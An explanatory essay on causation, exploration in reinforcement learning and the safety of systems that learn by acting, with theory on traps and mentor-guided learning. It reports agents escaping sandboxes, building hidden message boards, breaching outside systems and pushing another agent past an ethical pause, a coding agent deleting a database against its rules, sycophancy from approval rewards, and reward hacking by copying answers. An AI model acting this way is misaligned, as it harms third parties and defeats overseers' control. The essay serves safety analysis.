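# Learning by intervening and learning from passive data: the safety risks and the alternatives

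## The difference between watching and intervening

A machine learning system can find out what actions do by taking them, or it can study records of a world in which it did not act. Engineers use action to train programs that play games, walk robots across a floor or repair software, and records to train programs that forecast, classify and imitate. The choice matters for safety because an action tried in the real world affects people and property even if it was a bad idea, while reading a record changes nothing that the record describes. It is harder to establish what a system loses by only reading. The answer starts from a distinction in the theory of causation between observing that a variable has a certain value and setting it to that value.

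### Seeing and doing

A household barometer measures air pressure, which often falls before bad weather, so a person who sees the needle drop has good reason to expect rain. If the same person opens the case and pushes the needle down with a finger, the low reading is no longer a sign of rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* credits a version of this example to Jeffrey (1969). In that version, a fall in air pressure lowers the mercury in a barometer and causes a storm shortly afterwards, so the mercury and the storm go together although neither affects the other.

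In standard notation, P(Y | X) is the probability of Y given that someone has observed X, and P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y when someone intervenes to set X. The two can differ widely. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100, and a barometer's needle is low on 24 of the rainy days and 7 of the 70 dry ones. Of the 31 days with a low reading, 24 are rainy, so P(rain | low) is 24/31, or about 77%. Now suppose someone holds the needle down every day for the next 100 days. If the climate stays the same, about 30 of those days will be rainy, so P(rain | do(low)) is 30%, the same as the overall chance of rain.

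Deleu (2025), in *Generative Flow Networks*, works through the barometer case and gives the general rule for computing such quantities. A causal model lists the direct causes of each variable. The probability of any complete state of affairs is then a product with one factor per variable, and each factor is the chance of that variable's value given the values of its direct causes. To predict the result of an intervention, one strikes out the factor for the variable that somebody has set and keeps all the others. With W for the weather and B for the barometer reading (and air pressure left out for simplicity), this gives:

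P(W, B) = P(W) × P(B | W)

P(W | do(B = b)) = P(W)

The factor P(B | W) describes how the weather moves the needle, and it no longer holds when someone sets the needle by hand. But if someone could set the weather, the needle would follow it as usual, so in this small model intervening on the weather gives the same probabilities as observing it, and P(B | do(W)) equals P(B | W).

Intervening on a variable means setting it by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves the workings of everything else alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives this definition and illustrates it with a gas grill. The flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame. With the gas at its highest setting, the meat comes out well done. If someone forces the flame to low by other means, the meat comes out rare because it still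 depends on the flame, but the gas level stays where it was. An intervention can change a variable's effects but not its causes. A randomized trial, which assigns actions by chance, aims for this kind of intervention. When a coin flip decides who takes a new drug for high blood pressure, education and health insurance no longer influence who takes it.

Most practical questions are about the effects of an action. A shop that wants to know what happens if it doubles a price cannot rely on past sales at high prices, because those prices rose under different market conditions. Pearl (2018) uses this example in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* and concludes that passive observations alone are never enough to answer an interventional question, however many there are. Answering one requires an experiment, or data combined with causal assumptions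 that did not come from the data. Pearl's claim applies only to data recorded when nobody was experimenting.

### Policies, rewards and exploration

A system that acts needs a policy, a rule that says which action to take in each situation. A thermostat's policy fits on one line, but a robot's is more likely to be a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. In reinforcement learning (RL), designers assign a number, the reward, to what happens after the system acts, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. The learner isn't told which action was right, so it has to try actions to find out which ones lead to more reward. An action can also raise or lower rewards much later, because it changes the situation the learner faces next.

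A learner has reward data only for the actions it has tried. If it always repeats the best of those, it may never find a better one, so it has to explore, which means taking an action of uncertain value to learn what it does. One common method picks an action at random every so often. Another treats any untried action as promising until experience shows otherwise. Neither method checks whether the action is dangerous.

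A failed attempt usually does little harm. If a cleaning robot tries a clumsy mopping stroke and leaves a streak on the floor, it can mop again. An irreversible error, by contrast, is a mistake whose effects no later action can undo.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists "safe exploration" as one of five practical research problems about accidents. The problem is how to ensure that exploratory actions do not have negative or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploring. This wording permits some harm if the learner gains enough. In the paper's example, a cleaning robot should experiment with mopping strategies but should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. A badly chosen action may destroy the learner or trap it in a state that it cannot leave. Researchers had already worked on safe exploration, and the paper describes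 it as arguably the most studied of the five problems. The paper also gives the example of a person curious about tigers, who could buy a tiger or a book about tigers and would need very little prior knowledge to see which is safer. The book is passive data, meaning data that the learner receives without having acted to produce it.

### Three times at which a system can intervene

A system can intervene during training, in use with its learning switched off, and in use while still learning. This is trial and error only when the outcomes of the system's own actions change how it acts later.

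Training does not have to involve intervention. A language model takes no actions while it learns to predict the next word from existing text. A robot that learns to grasp by practicing takes thousands of actions, and it learns by trial and error because the results change its policy.

A system with its learning switched off can intervene as much as any other. A driving program with fixed parameters still turns the wheel, and a wrong turn does the same damage as it would during training. But the program isn't learning by trial and error, because it will drive tomorrow exactly as it drove today. For years, large AI models in public use normally worked this way. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes how developers adjust a model's weights in big steps before release and then freeze them, so a user who tells the model it did a good job doesn't change the weights.

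A model that learns in use also learns by trial and error, and its trials involve customers. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a commercial example from Cursor, which makes a code editor. Cursor releases a version of its coding model, Composer, converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts the weights, tests the result and releases it again, as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Cursor wrote that getting fresh data for an earlier model, which suggests code as the user types, meant deploying a new version to users to see how it behaved. A method of this kind gets its data by exposing people to a version whose behaviour is not yet fully known.

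It has become hard to tell whether a system's learning is switched off or in use. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, call a system "frozen" only if it carries nothing over from one exchange to the next. Other systems adapt within a conversation, keep notes that outlast it, or change their weights. By that definition, a chatbot with fixed weights and a memory feature is already learning in use. The agent built by Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later*, turns feedback from each step of a task into guidance for the next, while all its parameters stay fixed. It learns by trial and error, because the outcomes of its actions change what it does later.

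Where a system stores what it learns affects how easily people can remove it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that an operator can delete a harmful stored document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

Robot learning often falls between watching and intervening. For long-term use, *Physical AI* (2026) recommends a loop in which operators log a robot's successes, failures and human takeovers, update the policy offline, and validate the new version before releasing it. Between updates, the robot runs on a fixed policy. Over several rounds, this is a slow form of trial and error. People can reject a bad update in every round, though doing so doesn't undo any damage the robot has already caused.

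Feedback is also scarcer after a system is deployed. In a training environment, an agent could attempt the same task repeatedly, but a user may judge one finished result and move on. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) therefore limits an agent to one piece of feedback per task.

### Learning without new interventions

A system can learn from four sources without trying new actions in the world. The first is plain observations, such as a diary of weather and barometer readings. The second is logs of past decisions, such as a hospital's record of treatments and outcomes or a shop's record of prices and sales. Learning a policy from a fixed log is called offline reinforcement learning, and many of its methods rely on pessimism, giving low values to actions that the log covers poorly. The third is records of experts' behaviour, which the system learns to reproduce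 (imitation learning). The fourth is practice in a simulator, which may be a program that engineers wrote or a world model, a learned model that predicts what happens next.

Unlike the other alternatives, learning in a simulator is still learning by trial and error, but the trials affect nobody. The learner can explore freely, and its crashes waste only computing time. What it learns applies to the real world only to the extent that the simulator resembles it. Jackson and colleagues found it much easier to simulate the computer on which their coding model works than the person using it, and gave this as a reason for learning from real users. Amodei and colleagues recommended both simulation and expert demonstrations as ways to reduce real-world exploration, but expected that some would probably always be necessary.

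Observations, logs and expert records are all passive data, because the learner only receives them. They are not necessarily observational data, which are recorded while nobody intervenes in order to learn. Suppose a neighbour spends a month pushing the barometer needle up and down at random and writes down each day's weather. Anyone who later reads the notebook receives the data passively, but can still learn from them that pushing the needle does not bring rain. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about science, noting that the data in a paper do not become observational because someone reads the paper rather than writes it. The text used to train language models contains many records of interventions, from journal articles to accounts of how a programmer tracked down a bug.

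This limits how widely Pearl's conclusion applies. A learner that reads the report of a randomized trial has the results of an intervention without having intervened itself. Lampinen and colleagues went further and trained agents purely to imitate records of an expert who experiments first and then pursues a goal. When deployed on unfamiliar problems, the agents ran their own experiments and used what they found. This result depends on the agents being able to intervene once deployed. Lampinen and colleagues do not suggest that passive learning is as good as active learning, which can be substantially more efficient.

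Logs of ordinary decisions are easy to misclassify. A hospital's records are full of actions, but they count as observational because the doctors prescribed to treat their patients, not to run an experiment. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains what this means for a drug. The records show how the patients who received it fared, while a policy decision depends on how patients with a given history would fare if all of them took it. If doctors kept the drug for the sickest patients, it may look worse than it is, because severity is a confounder, a factor that influences both the treatment and the outcome. If the doctors had instead flipped a coin to decide whether each patient got the drug, the records would be those of a randomized trial, even though their format would be the same.

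Anybody deciding whether a system should learn by acting faces two questions. The first is how a learner's mistake about an untried action leads to damage, and when that damage is permanent. The second is which results require an intervention, and whether the learner has to make it. Some results require only a record of an intervention that somebody has already made. Others require the learner itself to intervene, which exposes somebody to a new trial.

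## How acting on the world turns a learner's errors into harm

A learner's wrong estimate about an untried action harms nobody until the learner acts on it. Four things can then turn the error into harm. First, learning by trial requires taking actions whose effects are unknown. Second, some effects persist. Third, the learner's actions change the data it learns from next. Fourth, software runs fast and in many copies, so one error can recur thousands of times before a person reacts. Persistence, speed and copying also cause problems for systems that have stopped learning.

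### Actions of unknown effect

Some of the actions that a learner tries while exploring will be bad, and the risk adds up. If each untried action has a probability p of doing serious damage, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n such actions does so is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each new action independently has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a serious accident, a learner that tries 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of causing at least one. A machine that takes 10,000 actions a day and picks one in every hundred at random reaches that 63% chance in ten days.

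The reward often leaves out the damage. Designers compute the reward from what they thought to measure, and few think to measure a stranger's loss. If a delivery robot earns reward only for each parcel it delivers, denting a parked car on the way doesn't reduce its reward, so training doesn't teach it to steer wider next time.

Developers of AI agents try to contain the risk with sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers where a model can run code without affecting anything outside. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's agents got out of their sandboxes during training that year. In May and June, OpenAI began reinforcement learning runs for several research models that it did not plan to release. In many of the training environments, it had not enabled internet access or communication between agents. On May 12 an agent left a note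 on a shared internal service asking other agents for a missing file, and on May 26 an agent reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on July 5 still did not know that the agents had built a message board.

In June, OpenAI's models accessed Australian government websites without authorization "during internal training and evaluation", according to the company's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Because this includes evaluation as well as training, the case does not count purely as an accident of learning. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the agents broke into a Medicare data portal that held private information but did not access individuals' medical records. Other breaches affected the New South Wales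 crime statistics bureau and the Victorian health department. OpenAI learned of the suspected breaches in mid-August and told Medicare on September 10. The government heard of them almost three months after they happened.

An agent can also mistake the real world for a simulation. On July 29 the testing firm Irregular notified OpenAI of an accident in an exercise where models had to find hidden information by attacking a simulated target. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup error gave them access, and the made-up name of one target matched a real website. A model attacked the real site as if it were part of the simulation, where the attack would have been harmless. The model was not learning at the time, because this was an evaluation, which does not normally change a model's weights.

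### Effects that last

In a training environment, an engineer can reset the environment after a failed attempt. Outside training, each action changes the world slightly, and the next action starts from that changed state. A wrong action can therefore keep causing harm after it is over, and how much depends on whether anyone can reverse its effects.

In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, gave a routine task to a Cursor coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent found a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting the company's database. Mallett (2026) reported in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that the deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours. Rental firms temporarily lost access to bookings and customer records. The founder, Jer Crane, said that three months of reservations were gone, but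 the company recovered its data two days later.

This harm happened while the agent was in use, and the report contains no indication that the model was learning. The agent's instructions already prohibited destructive or irreversible actions without explicit permission. When asked for an explanation, it listed the safety rules it had broken. Such a list is weak evidence about the cause, because a model writes its explanation afterwards from the same material that anyone else can read. The deletion shows that a written rule did not stop an agent that was technically able to break it.

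The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records a similar complaint from July, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and entire working databases without their agreement. A language model wrote that assessment from news coverage, so it carries less weight than the PocketOS case, which has a named victim and a timeline.

Whether a deletion can be undone depends less on the action than on whether a recoverable copy exists. The same nine-second deletion would have been irreversible at a company without one. Copies have the opposite effect in a leak, where any copy a stranger has made prolongs the harm. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images onto the internet in some of the 2026 incidents, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*. A company can change stolen passwords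 and take such images down, but people who have already seen the images may still remember them.

Lasting effects also undermine trial and error, which depends on trying again with better knowledge. A learner that has destroyed the thing it was working on cannot try again. There are proofs about what a learner can still achieve when its actions can have such lasting effects.

### Data that the system has shaped

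A learner that acts is partly the author of its own data, and its errors get into them in two ways.

A learner that acts on the world may stop collecting the data that would correct its errors. Suppose a music service wrongly concludes, from one skipped song, that a listener dislikes jazz. It stops playing jazz to that listener, so it gets no further evidence that could show the mistake. The data may also reward something close to what the designers wanted, but not the same. If users give a thumbs-up to six in ten flattering answers and five in ten frank ones, a model trained only on those ratings will drift towards flattery. More people then receive and rate flattering answers, and the new ratings reinforce the drift.

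Something like this happened to ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that most users then had, on April 25, and began withdrawing it on April 28 because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update combined several changes that had each looked useful alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI said it believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

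Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. The update put too much weight on users' approval, and the user trial could hardly have caught this fault because it measured approval too.

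OpenAI's cycle of gathering ratings, training a model and releasing it was slow. Cursor's can take as little as five hours, according to Jackson and colleagues. At that pace, a fault like GPT-4o's flattery that took three days to notice could pass through about fourteen versions, each trained partly on people's responses to the one before. Cursor does test every version before release, and programmers may notice broken code sooner than ChatGPT's users notice flattery. But testing may not be enough, since OpenAI also tested its update before releasing it.

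A learner's actions can feed back into its training even when no users are involved. After the incidents of 2026, OpenAI reviewed its agents' written reasoning from a training run that had contributed to one of the research models. Attempts at elaborate cheating, such as searching for hidden files or probing the limits of the tools, had become more frequent as the run went on. One agent, asked to recreate a software package, obtained the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. Training then reinforced this kind of behaviour, which OpenAI thinks may have made the model more likely to use similar techniques in later tests. The claim is cautious and rests on a review after the fact, but reinforcement learning would be expected to have this effect.

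Control engineers call a system closed-loop when the results of its outputs return to it as inputs. *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* argues that closed-loop systems pose the greater threat, because an open-loop system, which cannot respond to its own results, needs a person to improve it, and that person can refuse. The essay also concedes that the distinction is hard to maintain, because two open-loop systems can form a closed loop together.

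### Speed and copies

The number of errors a program makes before someone stops it is roughly the number of copies running, times the actions each copy takes per hour, times the chance of an error per action, times the hours until it is stopped. A clerk who makes 50 entries an hour and gets one in 1,000 wrong makes a mistake every 20 hours. A thousand copies of a program with the same error rate, each making 500 entries an hour, make 500 mistakes an hour. The copies also tend to make the same mistake because they share their weights, whereas two clerks usually make different ones.

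OpenAI's agents multiplied an error in this way in July 2026, during an evaluation. The company was testing several models, with fewer safeguards than it applies to released products, on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that require a model to exploit software flaws. The set included 198 tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and agents stuck on a task went looking for the answer on other companies' systems. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran code on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data. They also got into a system belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and an account on another service, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

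According to an independent investigation by the evaluation group METR (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and 700 of them joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had cleared the earlier message board when it repaired the damaged service at the beginning of July, but by July 8 the agents had built another, which made one agent's discovery available to all the others. The agents were therefore not frozen in Pacchiardi and colleagues' sense, because they learned as a group even though the evaluation did not change their weights.

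The agents passed on poor judgment as well as discoveries. One agent recognized that it should not run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's system and paused. Another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on. OpenAI also found agents that read the board, judged the activity unethical and left, but so many agents were at work that a few refusals did not stop the attack.

People reacted much more slowly. Axios reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. The agents began using Hugging Face credentials around July 10. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to start shutting down the runs, and the next day it linked them to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have called in the security team more than a day before the breach.

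OpenAI's new rules aim for an alert within 30 minutes of a warning sign, and give staff another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false before they are expected to pause the activity. A pause within an hour would have been quick enough for the attack on Hugging Face, which unfolded over days, but too late for PocketOS, whose database was deleted in nine seconds. Only limits set beforehand, such as withholding permission to delete, can help against errors that fast.

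OpenAI twice paused training for some of its models in 2026. In late July it halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, as it disclosed on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer. According to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

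The second pause followed an escape on September 20, when an agent working on an information-search task sent queries to a public chatbot. Kahn writes that OpenAI was both training and evaluating the model, while TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) places the event in a training environment and adds that the kill switch failed. The escape seems to have done little harm, but it happened a month after OpenAI had announced its stronger safeguards, and the company acknowledged a gap in its network controls. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that training resumed on October 1, with frontier models cut off from the live internet.

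### Counts without a rate

By September 26, a date given in TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026), OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents. The company was still searching about 50 petabytes of data for more such activity, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). Another developer, Anthropic, revealed in July that its agents had compromised the infrastructure of at least three entities, as Smalley and Greig noted.

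These figures show that the harm occurs, but not how often, because none of these reports gives the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. The count of organizations may be too high, because some that received notices may not have suffered damage, or too low, because some incidents came to light only when outsiders looked for them. For example, independent researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German programmers' wiki that had seen about 20 edits in the previous ten years. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

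A rate measured in the laboratory also would not carry over to ordinary use. OpenAI pointed out in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that models under development may not have finished their safety training. The company later built a test of how often a model attacks the infrastructure around it during ExploitGym. The tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT, but this ratio doesn't show how common the behaviour is in either setting. METR's figures give a proportion of 58% (700 of 1,200 communicating agents), but it describes a single event in which the agents were influencing one another. Any real-world value for p in the formula for exploration would therefore be a guess.

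### Human trial and error, and the cost of not acting

People also break things when they learn by trial and error. Engineers deleted live databases by mistake long before AI agents did. We don't make people learn only from books because of such mistakes, so it may seem unfair to hold machines to a stricter standard.

The objection works against a demand for zero risk, which would rule out nearly all learning. It is a weaker defense of how these systems went wrong. A trainee surgeon operates on one patient at a time, beside someone who can take over, and already knows that blood loss is dangerous. If the trainee makes a mistake, surgeons elsewhere don't repeat it within the hour. Society tolerates human trial and error partly because it is slow and local, unlike trial and error by 700 agents that share a message board.

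Refusing to experiment also has victims, though they are harder to identify. Imagine an illness with 1,000 patients a year, in which the standard drug fails 100 of them. Doctors don't know whether a new drug would halve the failures or double them, so they consider a trial that gives it to 500 patients for one year. If the drug is bad, the trial causes 50 extra failures and the doctors drop it. If it is good, doctors switch all patients to it, which prevents 50 failures in every later year, or 500 in ten years. Over that period, the trial is worth running even if the chance that the drug is good is only one in ten. A hospital that doesn't run the trial harms nobody by its own action, but it may be missing the chance to prevent those 500 failures.

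If doctors instead gave the new drug to all 1,000 patients and nobody counted the failures for three years, a bad drug would cause 300 extra failures, and the chance that it is good would have to be above three in eight to justify the risk. The drug is the same in both cases, but here one mistake can affect more people before somebody notices. The people running an experiment can decide that number in advance.

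In a reply to *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, a commenter pointed out that manufacturing plants have used closed-loop controllers with neural networks since the mid-1990s, and that engineers limit how far and how fast such a controller may change a setting. This precedent is a good argument against banning every system that responds to its own results, but it helps less with a general-purpose agent. A chemical plant has a known list of valves and temperatures, each with a safe range, whereas nobody had a list of what OpenAI's agents might try.

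Caution also takes money and time. OpenAI says its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, and reports considerable delays to its research. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation into the Hugging Face attack alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Whether that is expensive depends on how much harm the next escape would have done, which is as uncertain as the rate.

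The drug example also favours experiment by assuming that a bad drug can do only limited damage before the doctors withdraw it, and that the damage doesn't carry over to the next year's patients. If one trial could ruin the hospital, there might be no later years in which the benefits of a good drug could outweigh the risk.

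## Learning when a mistake may be permanent

A trap is a situation from which a learner can no longer reach good outcomes. Suppose each untried door in a long corridor has an independent 1% chance of leading to a trap. The probability that a learner can open 100 doors without reaching a trap is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For 500 doors, it is less than 1%.

Researchers measure a learner's losses by its regret, the reward it misses compared with the best policy. Suppose the learner's first room gives a reward of 0.5 a day, a better room somewhere along the corridor gives 1 a day, and a trap gives nothing. Over 1,000 days, a learner that never opens a door has a regret of 500. If it opens one door a day and reaches the better room after 100 days, its regret is only 50, but if it falls into a trap on the way, its regret is at least 950. Given the probabilities of these outcomes, the expected regret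 from exploring is about 640, so the learner would do better to stay in the first room. A longer life doesn't change this, because the trap lasts as long as the benefits of the better room would have.

Learning theorists usually want regret to be sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than time. If regret after T steps is √T, the learner loses 10 units of reward in the first 100 steps and 100 in the first 10,000, so its average loss per step falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and keeps falling. With linear regret, the learner loses a fixed share of the possible reward forever.

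Traps make sublinear regret impossible to guarantee in general. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives an example from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In one possible world, action A leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and action B to a reward of 0. In another, the rewards are swapped. The first choice is final, and the learner can't know beforehand which world it is in. Whichever action it picks, it gets no reward in one of the two worlds. If it flips a coin, it gets half the possible reward on average in both.

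Most of the theory avoids this problem by assuming that traps do not exist. Some proofs assume that the learner is reset after every attempt, and others that it can get from any situation to any other. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) assumes a condition called recoverability. Suppose a learner follows the worst possible policy and then switches to the best one. In a recoverable environment, its disadvantage compared with having followed the best policy all along shrinks towards zero the later it switches. Driving may not meet this condition, because the damage from a crash is often permanent.

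### A standard that forgives traps

Asymptotic optimality is a more lenient standard than sublinear regret. It requires that an agent eventually act as well as possible in every environment considered. Lattimore and Hutter defined a strong and a weak version in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). For example, an agent might choose between two levers, one that pays out two-thirds of the time and one that pays out one-third of the time. The strong version requires the chance that the agent pulls the better lever to approach 100%. The weak version requires only that the better lever's share of all pulls approach 100%, so the agent may keep testing the other lever, less and less often.

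"As well as possible" here means given the agent's current situation. In a trap all actions are equally bad, so any action there counts as optimal. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) points out that an agent that destroys itself on the first step and gets no reward afterwards still satisfies the definition.

Leike observed that asymptotic optimality, though a forgiving standard, doesn't allow an agent to avoid traps. Any trap might contain a hidden treasure, so an agent that meets the standard has to look. An agent therefore either gets caught in a trap or fails to be asymptotically optimal, a formulation Leike credits to Toby Ord.

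### The theorem of Cohen, Catt and Hutter

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) turned this observation into a theorem in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They assume that the agent is asymptotically optimal in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, and that the real environment has "No Heaven", meaning that no sequence of actions gives the agent close to the maximum reward forever.

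Under these assumptions, and for the strong version of optimality, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event stays accessible as long as recognizable opportunities for it keep coming up. At each opportunity, some fixed plan must have at least a probability ε of bringing the event about within a fixed number of steps. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or in a position where nothing it does could destroy it. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent in the real world could reach it only by losing a great deal of its ability. For example, an autopilot that cannot crash the plane is probably no longer flying it. The result for the weak version of optimality is almost the same, except that the opportunities have to make up a lasting share of the agent's time.

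The proof starts with an agent that carries out some plan only nine times in its life, despite having endless opportunities. A second world could behave exactly like the real one until somebody carries out the plan a tenth time, and then pay the maximum reward forever. A computer could simulate this world too, so the agent has to do well in it. But the agent never makes the tenth attempt, so it never sees a difference between the worlds and behaves the same in both. In the second world it keeps earning clearly less than the maximum, which one more attempt would bring, so it is not asymptotically optimal there. This contradicts the assumption.

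The same argument works for any number in place of nine, so the agent must carry out every such plan infinitely often. Some of those plans destroy it with probability at least ε. Its chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n, which shrinks to zero just as 0.99^n does for the learner in the corridor.

As a child, one of the three authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but an asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to settle the question.

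The theorem covers any event, so it applies equally to harm that the agent does to others. If an agent of this kind keeps getting opportunities to cut off a city's electricity, it will eventually do so or lose the ability. The theorem doesn't limit how long this takes, so an agent could run for centuries before either happens.

The theorem also doesn't apply directly to any program that could run because, as *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* showed, no computable agent meets the standard in all computable environments. A real program might meet it in a smaller set of environments, but the proof wouldn't cover that program if the set left out environments in which a tenth attempt brings perfect reward. The theorem is best read as showing that nobody can build an agent that is sure to find the best behaviour wherever it is put and also sure to stay out of trouble while looking.

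### An agent that rationally stops exploring

An agent can give up on asymptotic optimality and survive. Cohen and colleagues show how a Bayesian agent does this. Such an agent assigns probabilities to the possible environments, updates them on what it sees, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward.

In their example, one action is safe and always pays 0.5. The other is a gamble that pays 0 until some hidden date and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that the date never comes. It spreads the rest over the possible dates, with 1/4 on the first step and less on each later one. It also discounts the future, so that a reward one step later counts for 0.9 times as much. If values are scaled so that a constant reward of 0.5 is worth 0.5, trying the gamble once on the first step is worth:

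0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

This beats the 0.5 that the agent gets by never trying, so it should explore. Suppose it later tries the gamble on step 100 and gets nothing. That rules out every date up to 100 and raises the probability that the date never comes to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most:

(102/103) × 0.9 × 0.5 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455

This stays below 0.5, so the agent never gambles again. If the hidden date was step 150, the agent will get 0.5 forever when it could have had 1. The loss of a single reward is enough to deter it, even though the example contains no trap.

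Whether such an agent settles on a good policy depends on its starting beliefs. Leike studied AIXI, an idealized Bayesian agent that considers all computable environments, and showed that rigid enough starting beliefs can keep it on almost any policy that continues to earn some reward. When predicting a string of bits, for example, AIXI could settle for getting a third of them right, though random guessing would get half. A cautious agent therefore needs sensible beliefs about danger before it starts, and it can't get them by trying dangerous things. Cohen and colleagues compare this with childhood, when parents arrange a child's surroundings so that mistakes may break an arm but not a neck.

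### Asking a mentor

In the same paper, Cohen and colleagues describe an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. Instead, it sometimes lets a mentor choose the action, such as a surgeon if the task is surgery. The more Mentee expects to learn from a step, the more likely it is to defer. Because it starts with a finite amount to learn, the chance of deferring falls to zero, and in the long run Mentee gets at least as much reward as the mentor would.

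A simplified Mentee was tested on a grid of 100 squares, each with a 20% chance of holding a trap that subtracted 30 points at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise wandered at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than its mentor and than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. Only Mentee's exploration is safe by design, so a bad generalization can still lead it into a trap when it acts on its own beliefs.

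Mentee also has to track a probability for every environment it considers, which is rarely practical. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces these probabilities with a measure of how similar two situations are. In its model, a catastrophe is any irreparable harm, and each round has some chance of avoiding one. The chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product of the chances for each round, so it shrinks with every risky round, as it does in the corridor. The total risk that the agent adds to the mentor's must therefore go to zero as the planned run gets longer, so a low average risk per round is not enough.

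Some problems are too irregular for an agent to learn safely by asking a mentor less and less often, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell divide the possible situations into many small sections, where the right action in one section reveals nothing about the right action in the next. The agent never asks about most of the sections, so it has to guess. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but there are so many that catastrophe becomes almost certain. Their positive result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that is simple enough that the agent could learn the policy if mistakes were harmless.

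They also assume that knowledge transfers between similar situations. Write μ(s, a) for the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in situation s, and π(s) for the mentor's action there. For any other situation s′, there is a constant L such that:

|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L × distance(s, s′)

In other words, copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do now. If L is 0.5 and the situations are 0.02 apart, copying adds at most one percentage point of risk. A 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably carries about the same cancer risk as a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, a suitable measure of distance would have to put the two spots far apart. Without an assumption like this, an answer about one situation would not help in any other, and real situations rarely repeat exactly.

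Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the method to tasks in which the agent also has to earn reward and its actions affect what happens later, with no resets. On each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. It keeps a weight for each candidate policy and uses the weights to choose a provisional action.
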